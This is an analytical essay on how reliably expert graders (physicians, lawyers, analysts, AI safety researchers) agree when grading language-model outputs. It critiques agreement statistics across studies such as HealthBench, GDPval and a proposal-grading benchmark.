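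This shows only that GPT-4.1 applies these 34 criteria roughly as a physician would, not that either of them is right. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and each physician independently finds it 87% of the time. Two physicians would then agree on 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, close to the actual figure. A perfect judge would agree with a physician only 87% of the time, and the physician's mistakes in the other 13% of cases would look like the judge's.

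If most physicians share an outdated belief, the comparison favours a judge that repeats it over one that corrects it. High average agreement could also hide a modest bias towards certain answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench, but GPT-4.1 was the judge, so it was grading its own answers.

*NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, gives similar figures for four LLM judges. They matched 70.5% to 77.8% of physicians' verdicts on about 1,000 criteria, with kappas from 0.39 to 0.55. GPT-4.1 matched 77.6%, almost exactly the rate at which HealthBench's physicians matched each other, but its kappa was higher, at 0.55, because "met" and "not met" were about equally common in this set.

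OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026, based on clinicians' real conversations with models. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of the benchmark, describes three phases of review in which at least three physicians adjudicated every example. Adjudication should catch careless mistakes, but it also replaces several verdicts with one, so users of the benchmark would need the original verdicts to see which examples the physicians disagreed on.

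### Whole answers and single sentences

HealthBench has no version with broader questions to compare against, but *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison. Six physicians, hired through the freelance site Upwork at $25 an hour, graded answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had one answer from a medical team, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each answer for correctness, relevance to the question, and whether it communicated risks such as contraindications. They graded both the whole answer and up to six of its sentences, one at a time.

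The table shows their agreement. The sentence column has two figures because the researchers measured agreement both on individual sentences and on a single verdict derived from them.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The physicians' agreement of 0.90 on correctness is weak evidence that they could tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, because nearly every sentence passed. Average correctness scores in the sentence format ran from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts, regardless of how often graders use each verdict. On their three-point scale, two graders who each accepted a random 97% of sentences would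 reach a kappa of 0.91.

There is better evidence that the sentence format removed a bias. Physicians scored the medical team's answers 0.78 for correctness when grading them whole and 0.99 when grading them by sentence. These answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders had given them lower correctness scores for being short. If the medical team was right, as seems likely, the sentence format made the graders more accurate on these answers, but only by stopping them from rejecting sound advice. Nobody planted errors in the answers, so the study can't show whether either format helps physicians catch errors such as a wrong dose.

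Agreement on relevance showed the opposite pattern, probably because a sentence is often relevant only in combination with the sentences around it. Agreement on risks was low in both formats. To grade how an answer handles risks, a physician has to notice what the whole answer leaves out, which can't be judged from a single sentence.

Grading six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues recommend grading only three sentences, which takes about half as long as grading six and gives scores that correlate above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores. Because the three sentences are among the six, the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the scores of different sentences were unrelated.

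The physicians were about equally confident when grading whole answers (an average of 3.37 out of 5) and sentences (3.40), although with sentences they agreed more on correctness and much less on relevance. They gave one confidence rating per answer rather than one per quality, so higher confidence about correctness may have offset lower confidence about relevance. In a survey afterwards, they found grading sentences more demanding but felt slightly more successful at it. The study had no answer key, so it couldn't measure whether the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy.

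### Experts as authors of criteria

In HealthBench, physicians contribute much of their knowledge when they write the criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied what experts add at this stage in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users who had received help from such professionals, and five language models. All of them wrote criteria for a request before seeing any answers, then revised the criteria after reading three answers.

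The dietitians added knowledge that the request didn't contain. For a question about breakfast cereal, one required recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user required a list of every ingredient, and a model's criterion called for a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their potential impact. Anyone could check the dietitian's criterion against the packet, but a grader would need to know some nutrition to use the model's.

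Before seeing any answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, while lay users and models wrote none. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most often about conversations with missing context, so such criteria may be one of the more useful things experts add.

Reading the answers changed people's criteria. One dietitian saw an answer recommend paleo and carb-cycling diets, and added a rule against both. Before reading the answers, the dietitians had no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Some of this is ordinary learning from examples, but all the groups also drifted towards features that the answers already had, which ties the standard to whatever the models happened to produce. It makes sense to ask experts for criteria before showing them any answers, and to keep those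 initial criteria separate from later additions.

The study compared the criteria and didn't test whether people grade more accurately with the experts' versions. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers compared verdicts, but measured only how often graders agreed. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to each of 25 requests in their field. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields.

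The experts' explanations suggest a reason. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it turned a couple of vague symptoms into a likely diagnosis. The judge often missed such problems and tended to favor detailed answers. The evidence is limited, however. The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests the researchers compared one verdict for each of the 25 requests. If so, the gap between experts and lay users is four requests in dietetics and five in mental health. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

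### What health studies report about their graders

Grading is rarely this careful. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded health answers from language models. In 51 of them, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty, and at least 22 had only one or two graders. Five did not define the qualities being graded.

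Yang and colleagues cite five studies that acknowledged problems such as unclear criteria or too little training, but they don't count how many studies trained their graders or measured agreement. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 142 studies. Only a few described a checklist for graders, and the reporting was too sparse to show whether graders had adequate training. Five used Cohen's kappa and three used the ICC to measure agreement. Only 41 stated that the graders didn't know who or what had written the answers. Bologna and colleagues found agreement figures in just four of 14 studies with expert graders. For most of these studies, then, a reader can't tell whether a second panel would have given similar scores, let alone whether the scores were right.

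### What a narrower question removes

Narrower questions tend to raise agreement, but they can do this by removing either error or the judgement that developers hired the experts for. They seem to have removed error from the medical team's answers in CQA-Eval, since length doesn't affect whether a statement is correct.

Some questions are so narrow that graders have almost nothing to judge. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* reports 100% agreement between graders on whether each of 120 chatbot answers had recognised a complication of wisdom tooth surgery. Every answer fell into the same category, so kappa was undefined. The graders also agreed perfectly about which answers contained a potentially harmful recommendation, but only one answer did. The paper includes a caution about such figures.

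In other studies, the narrow question is informative but covers only part of what matters. Five graders in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* reached a kappa of 0.85 when they coded the safety of answers about diabetic kidney disease. Their single-grader ICCs were 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. A developer who kept only the safety codes would get more consistent grades but no measure of accuracy or empathy.

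Omissions are the hardest to grade. The physicians in CQA-Eval agreed least about risks, presumably because they first had to decide which risks a patient should hear about. If a rubric listed those risks in advance, agreement would almost certainly rise, and a trained generalist might be able to do the grading. But someone still has to choose the risks, and if one physician does that while writing the rubric, the agreement figures no longer measure whether a second physician would have chosen differently. If the list leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, graders who follow it will agree with one another and miss the interaction every time.

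Testing for this would require having two experts independently write rubrics for the same question, then checking whether the same answers score higher under both rubrics. Szymanski and colleagues collected separate criteria from five dietitians but didn't compare the grades each set would produce.

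## Professionals grading reports, finance and legal work

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders each wrote their own rubric for the same business questions and used it to score the same model answers. Across ten assignments, 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. The gaps were wider when the rubrics differed in detail or the graders gave partial credit differently. Because each grader used a different rubric, the figure can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the grader. It also doesn't show whether the same answers scored highest under each rubric.

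Experts also differ in how closely their expertise matches the question. A computer scientist who works on databases knows more about robotics than most people do, but less than a roboticist. This could matter a lot for long reports, which a grader who doesn't know the literature may judge mainly on how well they read.

### Research reports on familiar topics

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) varied how well graders knew the topic. The researchers hired five people through Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, to grade reports that AI research tools had written in answer to computer science questions. For each question, a grader spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports from different tools and giving them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted each ranking into three pairwise comparisons.

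In the first round, graders received random questions. In the second, four of the five chose questions in or near their own field. In the third, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. In the last two rounds, they also judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations before ranking it. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports.

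| | Random questions | In or near the grader's field | Grader's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 20 | 25 |
| Comparisons | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| Graders per question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement between graders | 55.0% | – | – |
| Agreement with the LLM judge's overall score | 51.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |

The 55.0% figure counts a comparison as a disagreement if one grader called a tie and the other preferred one report. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but that can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would only bring the total to 77.5%. They may have given full credit. If so, the two graders preferred opposite reports in about 17% of comparisons, and half credit would bring agreement to about 69%.

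Only the random questions had two graders, so the study can't show whether closer expertise makes experts agree more with each other. Hwang and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that the LLM judge resembles a near expert more than a deep one. The judge agreed with near experts in 39 of 60 comparisons (65%) and with deep experts in 43 of 75 (57%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to 24 percentage points, and even that is too narrow because it treats the three comparisons from each ranking as independent.

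The two rounds also differed in more than expertise. They used different questions, and the round with the graders' own questions included a fifth grader, whose main field was mathematics. That round also used a research tool called Falcon in place of Elicit. Elicit's reports had been a persistent source of disagreement between people and the judge, so removing them might have raised agreement, but Falcon's reports could have caused other problems. Someone who writes a question also knows what they wanted from the answer, which the LLM judge has to guess, and this advantage comes from authorship as much as from expertise.

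The study has no independent reference standard, so it measures only agreement. Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that deep experts are less accurate, because a grader who spots a mistake the judge missed will also agree with the judge less.

The results for separate qualities are also mixed. When graders moved to their own questions, their agreement with the judge on whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, which may well be because specialists demand more from a citation. But agreement on whether passages were relevant rose from 43.3% to 54.7%.

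Hwang and colleagues followed up on relevance by showing graders 151 passages, from 20 reports, where the graders had disagreed with the judge, along with the judge's reasons when available. Graders could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written, where they tended to call the difference subjective.

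This could mean that people with shallower knowledge are easier to persuade, or that they had made more mistakes and were right to switch. The researchers report a p-value of 0.004, but they calculated it as if the 151 passages were independent, when they came from at most five people. In both rounds, graders stood by their original verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, which seems more striking. The researchers had picked questions with unusually high disagreement, so this rate isn't typical of all the graders' verdicts, but it suggests that graders weren't firmly committed to many of their relevance flags.

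### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared this work with a model's version, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

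Each verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the distance between them, so a tie and a preference counted as half agreement. By this measure, agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the experts and an LLM judge based on GPT-5.

Two graders who picked at random would score 50% agreement on this scale if they never used ties, and about 56% if they used all three verdicts equally. With 70.8% agreement, the experts' average accuracy can be at most 85.4%, if accuracy also gives half credit for ties.

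A second check had similar results. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad the failure was. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, since the researchers presented each case as a failure and asked mainly about its severity.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised a model and shared an opinion of it would agree with each other more often without judging the work any better.

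Professionals reached almost the same raw agreement in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Their kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and regulation, and 0.35 on the arts.

As with HealthBench's physicians, a model that was always right could match the experts more often than they match each other. That paper is therefore wrong to treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the experts' verdicts.

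### Similar and dissimilar outputs

All of these percentages depend on which outputs the graders compared. Suppose one report is clearly better than another, and each grader independently prefers it 90% of the time. Two graders will agree on 82% of such pairs. If the reports are so close that equally careful graders pick the better one only 60% of the time, agreement falls to 52%.

Hwang and colleagues saw this in their own data. They ranked six research tools by the graders' preferences, then recalculated agreement for selected groups of tools.

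| Tools compared | Agreement between graders | Agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the best, close in quality | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three of the best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three far apart in quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two far apart in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

How good the LLM judge looks also depends on which tools are compared. Graders agreed with each other more than with the judge when the two tools were similar, but less when they were dissimilar. A judge could get the result for dissimilar tools without reading the reports. If graders prefer the stronger tool 84% of the time, they will agree with each other on 73% of comparisons, and a judge that always picks the stronger tool will agree with them on 84%. These figures ignore ties but are very close to the actual ones.

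In GDPval, too, graders agreed most on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement was higher partly because the verdicts were lopsided. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, whose work won 39% of comparisons, they would agree 52% of the time. A panel tested on a weak model can therefore look reliable even if it can't tell a strong model's work from a professional's.

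### Scores bunched near the top

Measures that correct for chance have a different problem when most outputs get the same score. Two studies, one of company filings and one of tax judgments, seem to show opposite results for this reason.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five graders scored five models' answers about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. They rated relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, so the graders showed almost no agreement beyond chance.

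The paper calls these graders experts, but according to its limitations section, they had backgrounds in engineering and language processing and weren't financial analysts. They had practised with a standard rubric, which makes them closer to trained generalists. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well finance professionals agree.

Alpha also understates how much these five graders agreed. Mohsin calculated it separately for each model, so it didn't capture agreement about differences between models. All five graders found DeepSeek more concise than Gemini, with average differences of 0.6 to 1.3 points. Most average scores were close to 4, so there was little variation within a single model for the graders to agree about.

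The published averages suggest that each grader gave one score to all ten answers about a filing, instead of scoring each answer separately. The study used 21 filings, and nearly all of the averages are multiples of 1/21. Scoring the answers together would even out the differences between them, and each alpha would be based on only about 21 items.

The tax study, by contrast, reports very high agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3 split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with PhDs in tax law graded the results for 28 issues on nine qualities, again from 1 to 5. Their agreement was at least 0.93 on every quality by Gwet's AC2, a statistic designed for when most items receive the same rating. But Cohen's kappa was −0.11 on whether the summaries were well written, which means slightly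 less agreement than expected by chance.

The published averages are precise enough to reconstruct how each expert scored the summaries. One gave 24 summaries a 5 and four a 4, and the other gave 26 a 5 and two a 4. They gave the same score to 22 summaries, which means they never marked down the same one. Observed agreement was 0.786 and chance agreement was 0.806, so kappa was slightly negative. Kappa is very unstable with so few low scores. If both experts had marked down just one summary in common, it would have been about 0.26.

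AC2 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. When nearly every score is the same, kappa's estimate approaches 1, while AC2's approaches 0. The version used here also counts a difference of one point as only a sixteenth of a full disagreement. For the writing scores, this gives

AC2 = (0.987 − 0.179) / (1 − 0.179) = 0.98

If two people chose summaries to mark down at random, one choosing four and the other two, their expected AC2 would be about 0.99. A high AC2 therefore shows that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but not that they would recognise the same bad one.

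AC2 would have made the finance graders look better too. Graders who ignored the answers, gave a 4 half of the time, and split the rest evenly between 3 and 5 would have an expected alpha of about 0 but an expected AC2 of 0.85. Much of the apparent contrast between finance and law therefore comes from the choice of statistic.

Piccioli and colleagues have better evidence of agreement elsewhere in the study. The experts separately listed the legal references that the court had relied on for each issue. One listed 67 and the other 69, and 66 were on both lists. They agreed somewhat less on what counted as an issue. One found 47 issues in 20 judgments and the other found 37, all among the 47. They had written the guidelines together and practised on 20 other judgments, so two tax lawyers without that preparation might agree less.

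Other legal studies found levels of agreement between these extremes. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts attended a training session and then assessed whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Three experts graded each document, with an alpha of 0.65. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, lists a weighted kappa of 0.49 for Swiss law exams and an alpha of 0.74 for the Greek bar exam. These studies used different statistics and graded different material, so their figures don't show that one group of lawyers grades more consistently than another.

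### What professionals can recognise

In finance, experts can disagree with an answer that another expert would defend. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected spreadsheets in which practising analysts had independently valued the same companies, then scored one analyst's figures using another's as the answer key. Across 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33, meaning a third of the figures fell within the usual tolerances.

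Analysts agreed most on figures they can look up. The risk-free interest rate, which comes largely from market data, matched in 66% of comparisons. The company's overall cost of capital, which depends on several judgements, matched in 13%. Even when analysts used data from the same financial year, no two of their share price estimates were within 10% of each other.

These analysts were building valuations rather than grading them, and a good grader might accept a figure they wouldn't have chosen. But a grader who marks a model's work against their own preferred assumptions would also fail the work of many other professionals. Lu and colleagues propose checking arithmetic exactly and accepting a range for assumptions, based on what professionals actually use. This is fairer to unusual but defensible valuations, though graders would also accept an error that most of the profession shares.

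Legal work leaves similar room for judgement, which makes grading accuracy hard to measure. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, therefore created the differences in quality themselves. They used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality on 30 realistic tasks, such as redrafting an indemnity clause. Practising attorneys then scored outputs against detailed rubrics that other legal experts had written, and also chose the better of two outputs.

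This study comes closer to measuring accuracy than the others because the intended order serves as a reference standard. When the researchers combined the attorneys' choices for each task, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended one. The order based on rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Choosing between two outputs also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric.

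Individual attorneys were much less accurate than the group. In single comparisons, they chose the output of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each pair of outputs received about 17 verdicts. If graders with that accuracy make independent errors, a majority of 17 will be right more than 90% of the time. Averaging worked well here because the attorneys' errors were mostly independent.

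The poor result for rubrics complicates the case for narrow questions. Splitting a judgement into parts often makes graders more consistent, but the parts may miss what separates good work from mediocre work. All three versions may have contained most of the points on the rubric while differing in how clearly they set out the argument. The similar rubric scores may instead have been accurate, if the prompts used to create the quality levels mainly changed how polished the work looked. An attorney with over 30 years' experience had checked that the differences between levels were realistic, but the version designed to be better may not always have been better legal work.

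## AI safety researchers choosing between proposals

Grading a research proposal means predicting whether its experiments are worth running. AI developers would like models to make such predictions, particularly in AI safety, the study of how to prevent misuse of AI systems and harmful behaviour by them. Testing whether models can do this requires expert verdicts for comparison. Baig, Joren and Benton introduced a benchmark built from such verdicts in *TASTE* (August 2026). They also recorded how confident the experts were before and after a discussion with a colleague, so their data give some indication of whether experts know which of their verdicts to trust.

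### Grading alone, then in pairs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of about 280 words each, three for every one of 45 prompts. The prompts describe problems that a researcher might bring to a colleague. In one, a company's tests show strong defences against attacks on its model, but new kinds of attack keep getting through.

The graders were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, drawn from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of them graded the proposals for each prompt. Each researcher first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rating their confidence for the prompt as a whole as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. Each researcher revised their own scores and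 did not have to agree with their partner.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Those two had not heard the first pair's discussion, which is a good feature of the design because partners who have just talked will tend to agree whether or not the talk improved their judgement. The table leaves out ties, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

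| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Preferences | Agreement after discussion | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 109 | 46% | 91 |
| Medium | 49% | 149 | 42% | 136 |
| Strong | 59% | 70 | 68% | 58 |
| All | 53% | 328 | 49% | 285 |

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement. The fall from 53% to 49% is small enough to be chance, and both figures are close to what guessing would produce. But a researcher's confidence predicted agreement better after discussion. Before it, strong-confidence preferences matched those of held-out researchers 59% of the time, compared with 52% for other preferences. Afterwards, the figures were 68% and 44%.

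These figures measure agreement and how it varies with confidence. They don't measure calibration, because the researchers reported confidence in words rather than percentages and nobody knows which proposals were better. A developer could still use them much like calibration figures, by keeping the strong-confidence verdicts and discarding the others.

Discussion could have produced this pattern by improving either the verdicts or the confidence labels. Better confidence labels seem the more likely explanation, because overall agreement didn't rise. A researcher who hears a good objection may keep the same preference but stop feeling sure of it. The number of strong-confidence preferences fell from 70 to 58, which fits this explanation, but the published figures don't track individual verdicts between stages, so they can't confirm it.

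Strong confidence seems to mark easy comparisons as well as good graders, because when one researcher was confident, others who had never spoken to them also seem to have done better than usual. If errors are independent, a confident researcher who is always right will agree with a held-out researcher exactly as often as the held-out researcher is right. Agreement of 68% therefore means that the held-out researchers were right at least 68% of the time on these comparisons. On the whole set, solo agreement of 53% would imply an accuracy of about 62% if all ten researchers were equally accurate, because 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53.

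All of this depends on 58 strong-confidence preferences reported after discussion, 30 of which came from one researcher. That researcher's agreement was only 62%, while the other six researchers reached 75% on the remaining 28. One unusual person therefore doesn't explain the finding, but 28 preferences from six people is very little data. Discussion widened the gap between strong-confidence preferences and the rest by about 17 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −1 to 36. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats preferences about the same three proposals as independent.

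### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
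| One researcher didn't know of relevant prior work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Training in evaluation could probably prevent many of the misreadings, for example by having graders summarise a proposal before they score it. A norming session could also clarify how closely a proposal needs to follow its prompt. The written instructions told researchers not to worry about this, so some must have forgotten or overlooked that instruction. Misreadings and confusion about the prompt's role together account for 22% of the disagreements.

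Training could also reduce disagreement about how to weight the criteria. The instructions suggested averaging the quality of a proposal's general direction and the quality of its method, and left each researcher to trade off importance against novelty. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple check of whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. The partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Neither had made a mistake. A stricter rubric could have made them agree, but only by replacing their preferences with the rubric-writer's, as a rule about disclaimers would have done for the psychiatrists.

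Researchers who don't know the prior work lack subject knowledge that practice in grading won't give them, although a quick literature search might. Expertise helps most clearly here, because someone who knows that a project duplicates a published paper has good grounds for marking it down. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower fields, which should help.

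The largest category, different expectations about the facts, is the hardest to deal with. Two researchers can disagree about whether a technique will generalise even when both are careful, well read and familiar with the rubric. Feedback could improve their predictions, but only if someone carried out enough projects to show whose expectations were right.

The percentages are approximate because a model wrote the summaries, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one, and because people don't always give their real reason for preferring something.

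### Discussion compared with a second look

Discussion takes researchers' time, so it should do better than quicker ways of using two people. Baig and colleagues tested one of these by averaging the two partners' solo scores. Agreement with held-out researchers was 57%, slightly lower than the 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion. They conclude that discussion adds something that solo scores don't contain.

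The comparison isn't quite fair to averaging, though, because the averages started from preferences that were strong before discussion, while the 68% comes from preferences that were strong after it. If discussion helps mainly by improving confidence labels, the averages don't reflect that benefit. A closer test would average the solo scores on the prompts where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion.

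The study also had no group that reread the proposals and revised alone. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) hints that such a group would have mattered. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects such as ethics, voting systems and AI safety, about half of them written by models. Graders scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including how central its target was to the argument and how strongly it refuted that target.

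For 52 of the critiques, four to six graders first scored alone. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a score only because of a substantive point, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each grader's scores were from the group's final average, using a weighted mean of the differences across the qualities. These distances ranged across graders from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after.

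Cooper had also reviewed most of her own scores before seeing anyone else's. This cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, which is most of the improvement that discussion could have brought. She could consult LLM judges' verdicts during the review, but felt that they helped much less than the second look itself. This evidence comes from one person, and her own final scores are part of the average. Still, if misreading causes about a sixth of disagreements between safety researchers, as Baig and colleagues found, rereading would probably help them too.

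### Where experts do agree

Cooper and colleagues found much more agreement than Baig and colleagues did. In nearly every case where graders initially disagreed widely, any two graders' final scores were within 0.3 of each other. The graders largely agreed on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

Two critiques show why this is possible. They respond to an argument in the dataset that is meant to derive a moral obligation from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This fails because reporting that somebody holds a moral belief isn't a moral claim. The second is that calling all her beliefs true, moral ones included, is itself a moral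 claim. Three graders gave the first critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first 0.9.

Graders can judge a critique from the text alone, but judging a proposal requires predictions about experiments. The critiques also ranged from worthless to decisive, while a model had filtered the proposals over several rounds before any researcher saw them. Of the safety researchers' 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. As with research reports, graders agree less when the outputs are close in quality.

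Three disagreements in Cooper and colleagues' test stayed large. In one, the graders kept finding each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, the critique was that somebody born without legs is no freer to walk than somebody whose government removed their legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the grader found the comparison. The third concerned a proposal to make residential districts match a country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because graders disagreed about whether the argument already accounted for that objection.

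These results also measure agreement, and the measure is more generous than the one for proposals, because each grader's final scores count toward the average they are compared with and all the graders took part in the same discussion. Another group might have settled on different scores. Solo scores are better evidence. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld graded, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model tested. However, the two had worked on the dataset together, and strangers with the same training might differ more.

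### How the benchmark reached 77%

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the judgments most likely to be reliable. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement on proposals for the same prompt from 68% to 83% but left only 18 preferences, so they also paired proposals written for different prompts. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

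Often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues checked the labels by randomly picking one held-out researcher's score for each proposal and treating the higher-scored proposal as the preferred one. This preference matched the label 77% of the time. The method may understate agreement a little, because people use a five-point scale differently. In a summary of the work, they report a more conventional figure of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

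| Version of the estimate | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 85 (7 ties left out) | 77% |
| Proposals for the same prompt | 17 | 82% |
| Proposals for different prompts | 68 | 76% |
| One held-out researcher scored both | 50 | 83% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | up to 52 | about 70% |
| Surplus pairs removed at random | varies | 70% to 82% |

The 77%, which the paper calls an estimate of expert accuracy, measures agreement with labels supplied by some of the same ten people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four supplied none.

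The figure is probably also higher than the same procedure would achieve on new proposals. Baig and colleagues compared 24 combinations of confidence, stage, type of pair and score gap, and the benchmark uses the ones with the highest agreement, some of which will be due to luck. They also collected verdicts on 24 further prompts, with four of the researchers and a slightly different way of generating proposals. Agreement was much lower, and they set the data aside as poorer in quality. The change in method may explain the drop, but excluding data because of low agreement risks overstating how well experts agree.

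The researchers also had only 90 minutes to grade the proposals for five prompts individually and 60 minutes to discuss them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. The professionals in GDPval took over an hour for each comparison. With more time, the researchers would presumably misread less and could look up earlier work, but they still wouldn't know how the experiments would turn out.

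High agreement could also reflect shared taste. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models judged more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). Their preferences were only weakly related to which proposal the models judged more important (0.07 to 0.23). The models may have misjudged these qualities. But if researchers from the same two organisations share a preference for novelty, they will agree with one another whether or not novel projects produce better results.

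### What near-chance model scores mean

The test covered nineteen models. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%, the lowest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

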